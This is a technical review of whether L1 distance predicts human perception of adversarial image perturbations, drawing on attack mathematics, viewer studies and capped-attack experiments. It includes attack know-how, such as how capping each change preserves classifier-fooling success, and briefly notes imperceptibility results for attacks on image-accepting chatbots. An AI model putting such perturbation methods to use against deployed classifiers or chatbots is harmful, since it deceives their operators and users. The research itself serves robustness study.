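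| Coordinate | Seed value | Gradient | L1 step, no pixel limits | L1 step within limits | L-infinity step, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.3 | +0.25 |
| B | 0.2 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Rise in loss | | | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Coordinate A can rise by only 0.3 before it reaches white, so the remaining 0.7 goes to B. The pixel limits spread the step over more coordinates, but half the coordinates remain unchanged.

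Croce and Hein calculated how many coordinates this step changes on average in an image whose values are uniformly random between 0 and 1. For realistic budgets B, the answer is a little over 2B, because a random coordinate can move half the range on average and so uses about half a unit of the budget. With a budget of 20, the step would change about 40 of the 150,528 coordinates. It would change only 20 in a seed image of pure black and white, where every coordinate that can move in its harmful direction has the full range available.

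L1 and L-infinity are the two ends of the family of Lp distances, which add up the p-th powers of the sizes of the changes and take the p-th root. For p between these ends, the best step against a linear loss changes each coordinate in proportion to $|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$, again ignoring the pixel range. At p = 2, a coordinate with twice the gradient gets twice the change. At p = 1.1 it gets 1,024 times the change, and as p grows towards infinity the changes become equal. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓ_p Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tried values of p from 1 to 2 on several image datasets and network types. They found the best compromise between sparsity (few, large changes) and smoothness at p between 1.3 and 1.5. They scored both properties with formulas, so the result isn't evidence of what viewers prefer.

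The derivation's obvious weakness is that real networks aren't linear. The gradient changes as the image changes, so an attack with many steps can pick different coordinates at each one. Practical attacks also deliberately depart from the single-coordinate step. Tramèr and Boneh's attack updates a top percentile of coordinates at once and skips those already at the edge of the pixel range. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also skips them, because an attack can otherwise get stuck repeatedly trying to brighten a pixel that is already white. Croce and Hein's attack begins by updating a fifth of all coordinates and updates fewer as it proceeds. By the last rounds, it updates roughly 2B coordinates, although the method doesn't enforce that number.

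The linear argument predicts a tendency toward sparse perturbations, but *Sparse-PGD* (2024) correctly warns that an L1 limit doesn't guarantee them. Chen and colleagues saw the tendency in their elastic-net attack, where samples with a smaller L1 distance tended to have larger L2 and L-infinity distances. Anyone who chose the sample with the lowest L1 distance as the least noticeable would often have got one with a larger maximum change.

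### Effective support

A single number can describe how far a perturbation is spread out. The effective support is

$$S_{\text{eff}}(\delta) = \frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}.$$

If k coordinates all change by the same amount a, the L1 distance is ka and the squared L2 distance is ka², so the squared L1 distance divided by the squared L2 distance is k. If the changes are unequal, this ratio is smaller than the number of changed coordinates. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2012) proposed the ratio for a different problem, recovering a signal from a small number of measurements. Lopes objected that L0, the number of nonzero entries, is unstable because a vector with a few large entries and thousands of tiny ones has the same L0 as a vector of the same length with equal nonzero entries.

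The three CIFAR-10 perturbations below all use the full budget of 4.

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 coordinates moved one level | 1,020 | 0.125 | 0.004 | 1,020 |
| 3 coordinates flipped, 255 moved one level | 258 | 1.73 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 4 coordinates flipped | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Three coordinates carry three-quarters of the middle perturbation's total, so effective support describes it better than L0 does. Its effective support is close to that of the four flipped coordinates, whereas its L0 makes it look fairly spread out.

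A reader can calculate effective support from any paper that reports both L1 and L2, although the result is approximate if the paper reports averages over many samples. In Sharma and Chen's comparison on MNIST, effective support is about 98 coordinates for the elastic-net attack at its highest confidence and about 416 for PGD. Duhme and colleagues use a rescaled version called the Hoyer measure, which ranges from 0 (all changes are equal in size) to 1 (only one coordinate changes). It is 0.43 for the first perturbation in the table and 0.98 for the last.

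A perturbation can have a large effective support and still contain a large peak. With the ImageNet budget of 20, an attacker could change one coordinate from black to white and use the other 19 units to change 4,845 coordinates by one level each. The effective support would still be 372. *Unknown sparsity in compressed sensing* (2015) describes a stricter count, the L1 distance divided by the largest change, which gives 20 here. Both counts ignore position, so twenty changed coordinates give the same result whether they are scattered across the picture or form a single white blotch.

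### Stripes moved by one pixel

A large L1 distance can also accompany almost no visible change. If a 224-by-224 picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted one pixel to the right, every pixel switches between black and white. The L1 distance is then 150,528, the largest possible between two pictures of this size, and the other three distances also reach their maximum. So does the effective support, so it does not show that the change is hard to see. But the new picture still has fine black and white stripes, and a viewer comparing the two side by side would have to inspect the edges to tell them apart. Shifting the pattern one more pixel brings the L1 distance back to zero.

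With stripes eight pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes only one pixel in eight, and the distance falls to 18,816. In general, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel gives an L1 distance equal to the sum of the differences between horizontal neighbours, apart from the edge, so the distance depends on how much fine detail the picture has. In a photograph whose neighbouring pixels differ by five levels on average, the shift would produce a distance of about 2,950, nearly 150 times the ImageNet budget.

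In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) tested whether people notice such shifts in photographs. Thirty participants viewed pairs of 256-by-256 crops side by side and judged whether the two were the same. They called the pair the same in 93.3% of responses when there was no shift, 80.7% when the shift was one pixel, and 56% when it was two. Ghildyal and Liu had told them that some pairs might be shifted, which probably made them more alert than ordinary viewers. But the study did not test stripes, and people would probably notice the jump if the two images alternated in the same place.

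Shifts like this can be adversarial. Ghildyal and Liu cite an experiment by Azulay and Weiss in which shifting images by one pixel changed a classifier's top prediction for 30% of 1,000 images. An attack limited to an L1 distance of 20 would miss nearly all such samples.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the same complaint about Lp distances in general, noting that a slight rotation or translation produces a large distance, while removing a few important edges can produce a small one. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) reports that, on MNIST digits, the human threshold for noticing a translation was 0.12 and the equivalent threshold for root-mean-square error, a form of L2, was 0.025. That measure is therefore about five times as sensitive to shifts as people are. The same mismatch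 arises when a sound recording starts a few milliseconds late, or when an extra word shifts every later word in a sentence by one place.

### Averages over a test set

Papers usually report the average L1 distance over many samples, which can hide a few samples with much larger distances. For example, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports an average of 2.87 for its attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. A set of 1,000 samples would have that average if every distance were 2.87, but also if 980 were 1.7 and the other 20 were 60, the distance at which *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* describes a thumbnail as barely recognizable.

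The average L1 distance limits how many samples can be far from their seeds. By Markov's inequality, the share of samples at or above a distance t is at most the average divided by t. With an average of 2.87, at most 4.8% of the samples can be at 60 or beyond, but as many as 72% could be at 4 or beyond. Even if every distance were exactly 2.87, some samples could have nearly three flipped coordinates while the rest had faint changes spread over the whole input.

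The average distance also depends on which samples are counted. Chen and colleagues average over successful samples only, which is common. An attack that fails on the hardest images leaves them out of its average, so its changes can appear smaller than those of an attack that succeeds on these images with a large change. Chen and colleagues' "average case" is also easy to misread. It means that the attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, while the best and worst cases are the wrong labels that were easiest and hardest to reach.

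Shirian and colleagues report medians because, they say, their measurements are strongly skewed and a few extreme samples would dominate a mean. The median is sensible for describing a typical sample, but it is the wrong statistic for a claim that people won't notice the changes, since nearly half the samples could have far larger distances without moving it. Such a claim needs the largest distance, or at least a high percentile.

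### When a small L1 distance limits every change

A small L1 distance guarantees a small change in every coordinate if the distance is below the largest acceptable change to a single coordinate. Croce and Hein (2019) give the corresponding conditions for sets of perturbations in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. If the L1 budget is no larger than the L-infinity cap, every perturbation within the budget also satisfies the cap. If the budget is at least n times the cap, where n is the number of coordinates, every perturbation within the cap also satisfies the budget. Between these two thresholds, each set contains perturbations that the other excludes.

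For an L1 budget to guarantee a cap of 8 levels out of 255, it would have to be 0.031 or less, enough to change eight coordinates by one level each. For the cap to guarantee the L1 budget, the budget would have to be at least 96 on CIFAR-10 and 4,722 on ImageNet. The budgets of 4 and 20 fall well inside the gap between these bounds. In Croce and Hein's experiments, which also used limits inside the gap, none of the samples from the L1 attack on normally trained networks satisfied the L-infinity limit, and none from the L-infinity attack satisfied the L1 limit.

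Shirian and colleagues get a more practical guarantee by capping the change to each coordinate at c, in addition to limiting the L1 distance to a budget B. An attacker who uses the whole budget must then change at least B/c coordinates, and the L2 distance can't exceed √(cB). With a budget of 20 and a cap of 4 levels, the attacker must change at least 1,275 coordinates, and the L2 distance is at most 0.56, down from 4.5 without the cap. The budget also limits how much of the picture can change by the full amount the cap allows.

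The L1 distance is also enough by itself if the attack is known to change every coordinate equally, as Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack does.

Even these guarantees concern only the size of the changes in pixel values. Four levels of added brightness might be invisible as scattered noise on gravel but easy to see as a sharp-edged shape on a clear sky. Visibility also depends on the screen, the viewing distance and whether the viewer can compare the image with the seed. The calculation includes none of these factors, so it cannot by itself establish when a change becomes visible.

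## Experiments with human viewers of images

The most direct test of the L1 distance is a 2019 experiment in which Sen and colleagues checked whether each seed has a single threshold distance.

### Three photographs and ten perturbations

Sen and colleagues used three photographs that often appear in adversarial research, the panda, a macaw and a cat, at 299 by 299 pixels (268,203 coordinates). For each photograph they prepared ten perturbations that a viewer could strengthen step by step. Eight of these moved a fixed set of coordinates, all by the same number of intensity levels. Coordinates below 128 went up and the rest went down. The sets were

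- one red value, either at the centre of the picture or at a random place (two perturbations)
- 288 values, made up of the red values of 288 scattered pixels, the red values of 288 pixels around the animal's eyes, all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, or all three colours of a central box of 8 by 12 pixels (four perturbations)
- all 30,603 values in a central box of 101 by 101 pixels
- every value in the picture.

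The other two perturbations came from attacks on the classifier Inception-v3, one using FGSM (Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack) and the other using PGD.

Participants stopped when they could just see a difference. For the first eight perturbations, each step was one level, and participants who still saw no difference after 128 steps could give up.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which the picture stayed the same until the twentieth step and then became very noisy. The analysis includes only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of the change in all four checks.

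### L1 distances at the threshold

Viewers noticed different perturbations of the panda photograph at different L1 distances, whereas a measure that matched what people notice would give the same threshold for each. The median threshold was 1,068,581 levels for the FGSM perturbation, about 120 times the 8,928 levels for the 96 scattered pixels. If the two sets of thresholds came from the same distribution, the probability of a gap at least this large would be $6.4 \times 10^{-19}$. With 42 people in each set, that means the two sets hardly overlap.

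The table adds three more perturbations of the panda. Their L1 distances are the number of changed coordinates multiplied by the median change.

| Perturbation of the panda | Coordinates changed | Median change at threshold, levels | L1 at threshold, levels | L1 at threshold, 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 scattered pixels, all colours | 288 | 31 | 8,928 | 35 |
| 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 16,560 | 65 |
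| Box of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 | 183,618 | 720 |
| FGSM | nearly all | about 4 | 1,068,581 | 4,190 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | about 2,548,000 | 9,992 |

An L1 limit would have to be below 35 to keep the 96 pixels unnoticed. That limit would also rule out FGSM perturbations with L1 distances more than 100 times as large, which the typical viewer also missed.

The original panda attack moved each coordinate by one level, about a quarter of the FGSM threshold here. At this image size, changing every coordinate by one level gives an L1 distance of 268,203 levels, thirty times that of the just-noticeable dots. This confirms with real viewers that a change nobody notices can have a far larger L1 distance than one people do notice.

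The perturbations in the last two rows of the table both move nearly every coordinate by the same amount, so at equal strength they have almost the same L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity distances. Yet viewers noticed one at about 4 levels and the other at 9.5. The FGSM changes vary from pixel to pixel and look like grain, whereas the whole-picture perturbation lightens dark areas and darkens light ones, which mostly makes the picture look a little flatter.

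Differences between people's eyesight or screens can't explain these gaps, because the same 42 people judged every perturbation. Slow reactions can't explain them either. Someone holding down a key may overshoot by a step or two, which affects a threshold of 6 more than one of 31, but subtracting two steps from every threshold only reduces the ratio between the whole picture and the 96 pixels from 285 to 241.

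### A test that covers every norm

Similar comparisons ruled out L0, L2 and L-infinity. In the cat image, for example, the median change at the threshold was 35 levels for the small box and 12 for the large one, whereas the two should be equal under L-infinity. The comparisons did not rule out any other value of p, such as 1.5 or 7.

Sen and colleagues found a way to test them all at once. If s coordinates each change by a levels, the Lp distance is

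$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{s} a^p\right)^{1/p} = a\,s^{1/p}.$$

In the cat image, changes to 288 scattered red values reached the threshold at a median of 62 levels, while changes to 288 red values around the eyes reached it at a median of 37 (p-value $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$). No pixel norm fits this result, because under any such norm, two perturbations that change the same number of values $s$ would reach the threshold at the same amplitude $a$, whatever $p$ is.

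Sen and colleagues suspected that viewers pay more attention to eyes. That is plausible, but the changed pixels around the eyes were also much closer together than the scattered ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, the position of the changes matters, so the result counts against any measure that uses only their sizes, including effective support, which is 288 for both perturbations.

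Two more tests on the panda support the same conclusion. Viewers noticed a change to 288 values at 57.5 levels when these were the red values of 288 pixels, but at only 31 levels when they were all three colour values of 96 pixels. Viewers also noticed a change to the large box at 6 levels but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5, so extending the change beyond the box made it harder to see. No norm can reproduce this result, because changing more coordinates by the same amount never reduces the distance. Sen and colleagues guess that the edge of the box stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

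### Changes to a single colour value

Many viewers never saw the smallest perturbations. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, reanalysed the data from the same 42 people and reported that participants gave up in 50.8% of trials with the central red value and 51.6% with the random one. When they gave up, the value had moved by half its range.

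A concentrated perturbation is not always visible. Changing one pixel's red value is as concentrated as a perturbation can be, and people missed that change about half the time, even though they could look at the seed again.

An L1 limit of 20 allows nearly seven pixels to change from black to white. Such concentrated changes should concern anyone relying on that limit, but the experiment by Sen and colleagues provides little evidence about them. It tested no changes to more than one but fewer than 288 coordinates, and no coordinate changed by more than about half its range.

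The 2020 paper gives an example of a small, fairly concentrated change that viewers miss. Inception-v3 labels the cat a lynx when the 8-by-12 box on it changes by 20 levels or more, but the typical viewer notices nothing until the change reaches 35 levels. On a 0-to-1 scale, the L1 distance is 22.6 at 20 levels and 39.5 at 35. Changes in between cause misclassification without the typical viewer noticing them, and a defence that covers only L1 distances up to 20 would miss them all.

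### The best-fitting measure

To compare measures, Sen and colleagues divided the largest threshold distance among each photograph's ten perturbations by the smallest. A measure that matched human perception would give a ratio of 1. The table shows the ratios based on medians, excluding trials in which people gave up.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 49,559 (printed as 499,559) | 46,460 |
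| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network activations, L2 | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The L1 figure printed for the macaw almost certainly has an extra 9, since the L2 and L3 ratios for the same photograph imply a value of 49,559.

The L1 ratios depend heavily on the results for single red values, which makes them weaker evidence than they look. For the panda, the published ratios imply that people who reported seeing a change to a single red value did so at a median of about 35 levels. It is odd that this is less than the 57.5 levels needed to notice changes to 288 scattered red values, even allowing for the less sensitive viewers who had given up. Some of the people who reported seeing the single change were probably guessing. The factors of 120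 and 285 for the panda avoid this problem and are better evidence.

L3 fitted best in the 2019 analysis, in which Sen and colleagues divided each threshold distance by the norm of the seed and looked for the measure whose results varied least. L3 also has the lowest ratio for the macaw and the cat, though not for the panda. It is still a poor fit, because the L3 distance at the threshold in the five-row panda table above ranges from about 188 for the large box to 613 for the whole picture. This factor of 3.3 is much better than 285 but too large for a reliable limit.

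Three more elaborate measures also failed. Earth mover's distance, as used here, measures how far one picture's pixel values would have to move to match the other's, ignoring where the pixels are. For the cat picture, this distance was much larger at the whole-picture threshold than at the small-box threshold.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images in small windows. For the panda image, viewers' thresholds for FGSM and for the whole-picture change differed significantly in SSIM ($p = 1.1 \times 10^{-9}$).

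The third measure was the distance between Inception-v3's internal activations for the two pictures. For the macaw, the median distance at the threshold was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for PGD. The larger distance for PGD isn't surprising, since PGD altered the picture to fool that same network.

### How vision combines small differences

Vision scientists had been using the same formula as the Lp distance for decades. They model early vision as a large set of detectors, each responding to a small part of the scene and to stripes of a certain width and orientation. If the i-th detector's response is $r_i$, the overall response is

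$$R = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i|^m\right)^{1/m}.$$

This is called Minkowski summation. With an exponent m of 1, the responses add up, as in the L1 distance. As m grows, the strongest responses count for more, until only the largest matters.

Experimenters can measure the exponent m from how a pattern's visibility depends on its area. If n detectors respond equally, R is $n^{1/m}$ times the response of one detector, so the contrast needed for detection is proportional to $n^{-1/m}$. Contrast is how far the light and dark parts of a pattern depart from its average brightness. Doubling the area of a faint pattern would halve the contrast needed to see it if m = 1, but would reduce that contrast by only 16% if m = 4.

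The measured values of m are well above 1. *Area summation in human vision at and above detection threshold* (Meese and Summers, 2007) describes earlier results for gratings, which are patterns of soft-edged stripes. Once a grating has more than a few stripes, the detection threshold falls roughly as the third or fourth root of its area, so m is between 3 and 4. *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes* (To, Lovell and colleagues, 2008) cites a best-fitting exponent of about 3.5 for gratings and 4 for spotting objects against natural backgrounds.

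To and colleagues then tested the formula on differences that were easy to see. Observers rated how different two photographs looked when, for example, an object had changed colour, when it had moved, and when it had done both. Across 704 such sets, the combined rating was well below the sum of the two separate ratings and slightly above the larger one. An exponent of 2.84 fitted best. If each change alone scores 20, the predicted score for both is 40 by simple addition and 25.5 with an exponent of 2.84. The observers combined whole features such as colour and position, so the result supports the general rule more than any particular exponent for pixels.

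Sen and colleagues' panda thresholds roughly fit this pattern. The large box changes 106 times as many coordinates as the 96 scattered pixels, and its threshold is about a fifth as high, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.8. The same calculation gives 3.3 for FGSM and 5.8 for the whole picture. With an exponent of 1, viewers who needed 31 levels to see the scattered pixels would have noticed a whole-picture change of 0.03 levels, a thirtieth of the smallest change an image file can store.

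#### Why the exponent is above 1

The traditional explanation is probability summation. If each detector has its own chance $P_i$ of picking up the change, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - P_i).$$

Near the threshold, a detector's chance of responding rises roughly as the third or fourth power of contrast. Doubling a small change in one place can therefore make it easier to see than repeating it in several other places. The L1 distance is the same for one change of 2 and two changes of 1, which would match what viewers see only if the chance of responding were proportional to contrast.

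Meese and Summers disagree with this explanation. They argue that the visual system does add up contrast over an area, but that the benefit is small because a larger area also brings in more noise and reaches less sensitive parts of the retina. To test this, they faded out alternate patches of a grating and then filled them back in, keeping its outer size the same. Filling in the patches doubled the summed contrast and reduced the threshold by a little under half for the only observer in the first experiment, a co-author. In a second experiment, which measured the threshold for contrast added to a clearly visible grating, filling in the patches roughly halved the threshold on average for six observers.

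That is about what an exponent of 1 predicts, and it is the best evidence from vision research for simply adding up changes. But it applies to one striped pattern within a fixed area. An L1 distance between images also adds up changes that differ in colour, pattern and position, and Sen and colleagues' viewers weighed those changes very differently.

*Grid-texture mechanisms in human vision* supports the part of the argument about the retina. Thresholds for gratings usually stop improving once the pattern is large, but in this study they kept improving as the pattern grew when the experimenters adjusted the contrast to compensate for weaker vision away from the centre of gaze.

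#### Contrast sensitivity and masking

People can also detect stripes of medium width at lower contrast than very broad or very fine ones. This probably helps explain why viewers noticed the grain FGSM added to the panda image sooner than a smooth change of the same size.

Whatever is already in the picture matters too. In Meese and Summers's model, the response to a pattern is

$$\frac{\sum_i |r_i|^{2.4}}{z + \sum_i |r_i|^{2}},$$

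where z is a constant. A strong pattern in the original picture makes the denominator large, so a small addition has less effect on the response. This is masking, and it is why noise is harder to see on gravel than on a clear sky. A very faint background pattern has the opposite effect and makes an addition slightly easier to detect.

The L1 distance uses only the differences between the seed and the adversarial sample, so it can't account for masking, where texture in the image makes changes harder to see. Setting a separate threshold for every seed doesn't fix this. In a photograph of gravel under a clear sky, the L1 distance at which viewers notice a change depends on whether the attacker alters the gravel or the sky.

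### People's labels at a fixed distance

A year before Sen and colleagues, Sharif and colleagues had instead asked whether a small distance guarantees that people still recognize what the picture shows. They ran one online study for each of L0, L2 and L-infinity, with 399 participants in total, using MNIST digits for L0 and CIFAR-10 thumbnails for the other two.

Each participant labelled 25 images, all of the same kind. There were three kinds. The first was unaltered, and the second came from an attack meant to mislead only the network. The third was about as close to the seeds as the second but was meant to mislead people as well. To make the third kind for L0, a member of the team redrew the digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For the other two distances, the attack was designed to favour images with a low SSIM.

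| Distance | Unaltered images | Attack on the network only | Meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of labels that were correct. People who saw the redrawn digits almost always mislabeled them, but were nearly as confident as the other participants.

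Sharif and colleagues didn't test L1, but an upper bound on the average L1 distance can be calculated from the digit study. The redrawn digits differed from their seeds in 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 pixels, and no pixel can change by more than 1, so the average L1 distance was at most about 35. Under the limit of 60 that *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* applied to MNIST, an attacker could therefore turn many digits into different ones, and a classifier that changed its answer would be correct.

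Asking people to label images is an insensitive test of whether a change is visible, as Sen and colleagues pointed out, because people notice changes much smaller than those that would make them mistake a truck for a ship. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether an image would look suspicious.

### Viewers' rankings compared with L1

Two later studies allow a direct comparison between L1 and people's judgments of which images look more altered.

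*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* showed 20 students and researchers ten images of traffic signs and CIFAR-10 objects, each with up to 20 altered versions, and asked them to pick the five versions closest to each source image. An individual's picks differed from the group's average choice by 0.73 of a pick. The five versions with the smallest L1 distance differed from the group's choice more, by 1.18 picks.

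The paper takes this as evidence that L1 ranks images differently from people. L1 does rank them differently, but it was less than half a pick worse than a typical participant. Random choices from all 20 displayed versions would have differed by 3.75 picks.

This may have been an easy test for L1, because a single search process generated all the versions of an image. The search settings match those the paper uses elsewhere to darken whole colour channels. If the same method produced these versions, they differed mainly in how much of each colour they had lost, and L1 should be good at ranking changes that follow the same pattern but differ in strength.

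*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four attacks on chatbots that accept images. These included M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, and the paper's improved version, M-Attack-V2. All four attacks had the same L-infinity cap of 16 levels. Ten participants each saw ten images from each attack and picked the 20 of these 40 images that looked most altered.

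| Attack | Mean L1 per coordinate, 0–1 scale | The same in levels | Share of images picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 0.059 | 15.0 | 54% |
| AnyAttack | 0.054 | 13.8 | 84% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.038 | 9.7 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 0.030 | 7.7 | 30% |

The L-infinity cap is the same for all four attacks, so it predicts no difference between them. L1 distance does better, because people more often picked the two attacks with the larger L1 distances. But it ranks those two in the wrong order, by a wide margin. M-Attack-V2's L1 distance is also about a quarter larger than M-Attack's, although people picked the two about equally often. L2 distance ranks the four attacks in the same order as L1, so the results don't support one measure over the other.

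The percentages in the last column compare the attacks with each other and are not detection rates. Zhao and colleagues told participants that exactly half of the 40 images were altered, when all of them were. Everyone had to pick 20, so the four percentages must average 50. Someone who could see the noise in every image would still have had to leave out half of them. The 30% for M-Attack means that its images looked less altered than the others, not that 70% of them passed unnoticed.

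### With and without the seed

In a separate study, Zhao and colleagues showed participants 50 images one at a time, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and asked them to label each as perturbed or clean. At the cap of 16 levels, participants caught 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At a cap of 8, they caught 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%.

The average change at the higher cap is nearly 10 levels per coordinate, whereas Sen and colleagues' typical viewer noticed FGSM's changes on the panda at about 4. The comparison is loose because the images and attacks differ, but much of the gap is probably due to Sen and colleagues' participants starting from the original image and being able to return to it. These participants saw only the altered image.

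The layout seems to matter even when viewers can see the seed. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) placed original and altered photographs of faces side by side and asked 26 volunteers which one was altered. When changes were capped at 4 levels, the volunteers did no better than chance. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, each new version replaced the previous one in the same place, which makes differences easier to spot than looking back and forth between two pictures.

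An L1 threshold from one of these settings therefore shouldn't be used in another. The six election experts who settled on a budget of 20 were judging printed ballot marks, which are very different from a photograph that changes on a screen at the press of a key.

All these viewers knew they were looking for alterations. People who are just browsing would miss more, and how much more may depend on the type of change. A photograph with slightly lower contrast looks ordinary without the seed to compare it with, but a bright dot on a plain wall may still catch the eye. If so, the L1 distances at which people start to notice different types of change could vary even more in everyday viewing than in Sen and colleagues' experiment.

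The experiment has other weaknesses. It used only three photographs, and all participants saw the trials in the same order. They always started from the unaltered picture and worked upwards, so impatience or expectation could have affected when they stopped. These weaknesses are good reasons not to treat 8,928 levels, or any other figure from the study, as a general threshold. They do much less to undermine the main finding, because the hypothesis is that L1 works for every seed, and one clear failure is enough to refute it.

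An independent replication with more photographs would still be valuable. The 2020 paper uses the same data, so it isn't independent. Later viewer studies have tended to vary the L-infinity cap instead. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a study in which 330 people judged single images at caps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. A study of that size that fixed the L1 distance and varied the number of pixels it was spread over would cover the range between one coordinate and 288, which Sen and colleagues left untested.

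## Attack experiments: the same L1 distance concentrated or spread out

Experiments on classifiers can show whether an L1 attack needs to concentrate its changes, and how much less often it succeeds when it has to spread the same L1 distance more thinly. They can't show how visible the concentrated changes are.

### A cap on every coordinate

Shirian and colleagues kept their L1 budgets of 4 for CIFAR thumbnails and 20 for ImageNet photographs, and added a cap c on the change to any one coordinate. A perturbation δ of a seed x then has to satisfy

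$$\|\delta\|_1 \le B, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

They lowered the cap from 1, which has no effect, to 64/255, 32/255, 16/255, 8/255, 4/255 and 2/255, and counted how often each attack still fooled the classifier.

The experiments used three attacks: APGD-L1, from *Mind the Box*; SLIDE, from Tramèr and Boneh; and FMN-L1, which searches for the smallest L1 distance that changes the label. Each attack ran against two networks on each of three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), for a total of 18 settings. CIFAR-100 is a set of thumbnails like CIFAR-10, but with 100 kinds of object instead of ten.

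Each step of an attack proposes a perturbation that may break the limits. The program then replaces it with the nearest perturbation, in straight-line distance, that obeys them:

1. Shrink every proposed change by the same amount λ, and set any change smaller than λ to zero.
2. Cut back any change that still exceeds the cap or would leave the pixel range.
3. Add up the sizes of the changes. If the total is over the budget, try a larger λ, and if it is under, a smaller one, until the two match.

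If the total is already within the budget at λ = 0, no shrinking is necessary. The table shows an example with four coordinates, a budget of 1 and a cap of 0.4, in which every coordinate has room to move. The last column shows the result of running the attack without a cap and trimming its output afterwards.

| Coordinate | Proposed change | No cap (λ = 0.2) | Cap during the attack (λ = 0.05) | Cap applied afterwards |
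|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| C | +0.2 | 0 | +0.15 | 0 |
| D | −0.1 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| L1 distance | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

When the cap applies during the attack, the distance that A can't use goes to B, C and D, whereas trimming afterwards discards it. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16 levels, APGD-L1 succeeded 92.2% of the time with the cap applied throughout and 46.7% with trimming. For FMN-L1 the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. FMN-L1 probably loses more because it searches for samples that only just change the label, so almost any trimming makes them fail. An experimenter who tried only trimming would wrongly conclude that these attacks depend on their largest changes.

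### What the attacks lost

For each setting, Shirian and colleagues picked the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. A cap of 32 levels or less was enough in all 18 settings. The median setting kept 97% of its success. The typical largest change fell by 80%, and effective support, roughly the number of coordinates the change is spread over, nearly tripled. The table shows seven of the settings.

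| Images and network | Attack | Cap chosen, levels | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in largest change | Effective support multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | APGD-L1 | 16 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | SLIDE | 32 | 89.3% | 88.1% | 48% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | APGD-L1 | 2 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 97% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | APGD-L1 | 4 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% | 8.4 |
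| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SLIDE | 8 | 86.3% | 83.4% | 80% | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FMN-L1 | 8 | 89.7% | 88.8% | 84% | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | APGD-L1 | 4 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 96% | 7.5 |

ResNet-50 classified 766 of 1,000 photographs correctly before the attack. With no cap on the size of individual changes, APGD-L1 fooled the network on 682 of these, and the largest change in a photograph was typically about 120 levels. With each change capped at 4 levels, it fooled the network on 651 photographs, 31 fewer than without the cap.

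In two rows of the table, an attack succeeds more often with a cap than without one. Every perturbation that obeys the cap also obeys the plain L1 budget, so the uncapped attack must have failed to find perturbations that were available to it. Against ViT-B/16, APGD-L1 succeeded 63.5% of the time without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32 levels. The success rate with the chosen cap of 4 levels is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the highest rate measured in that setting.

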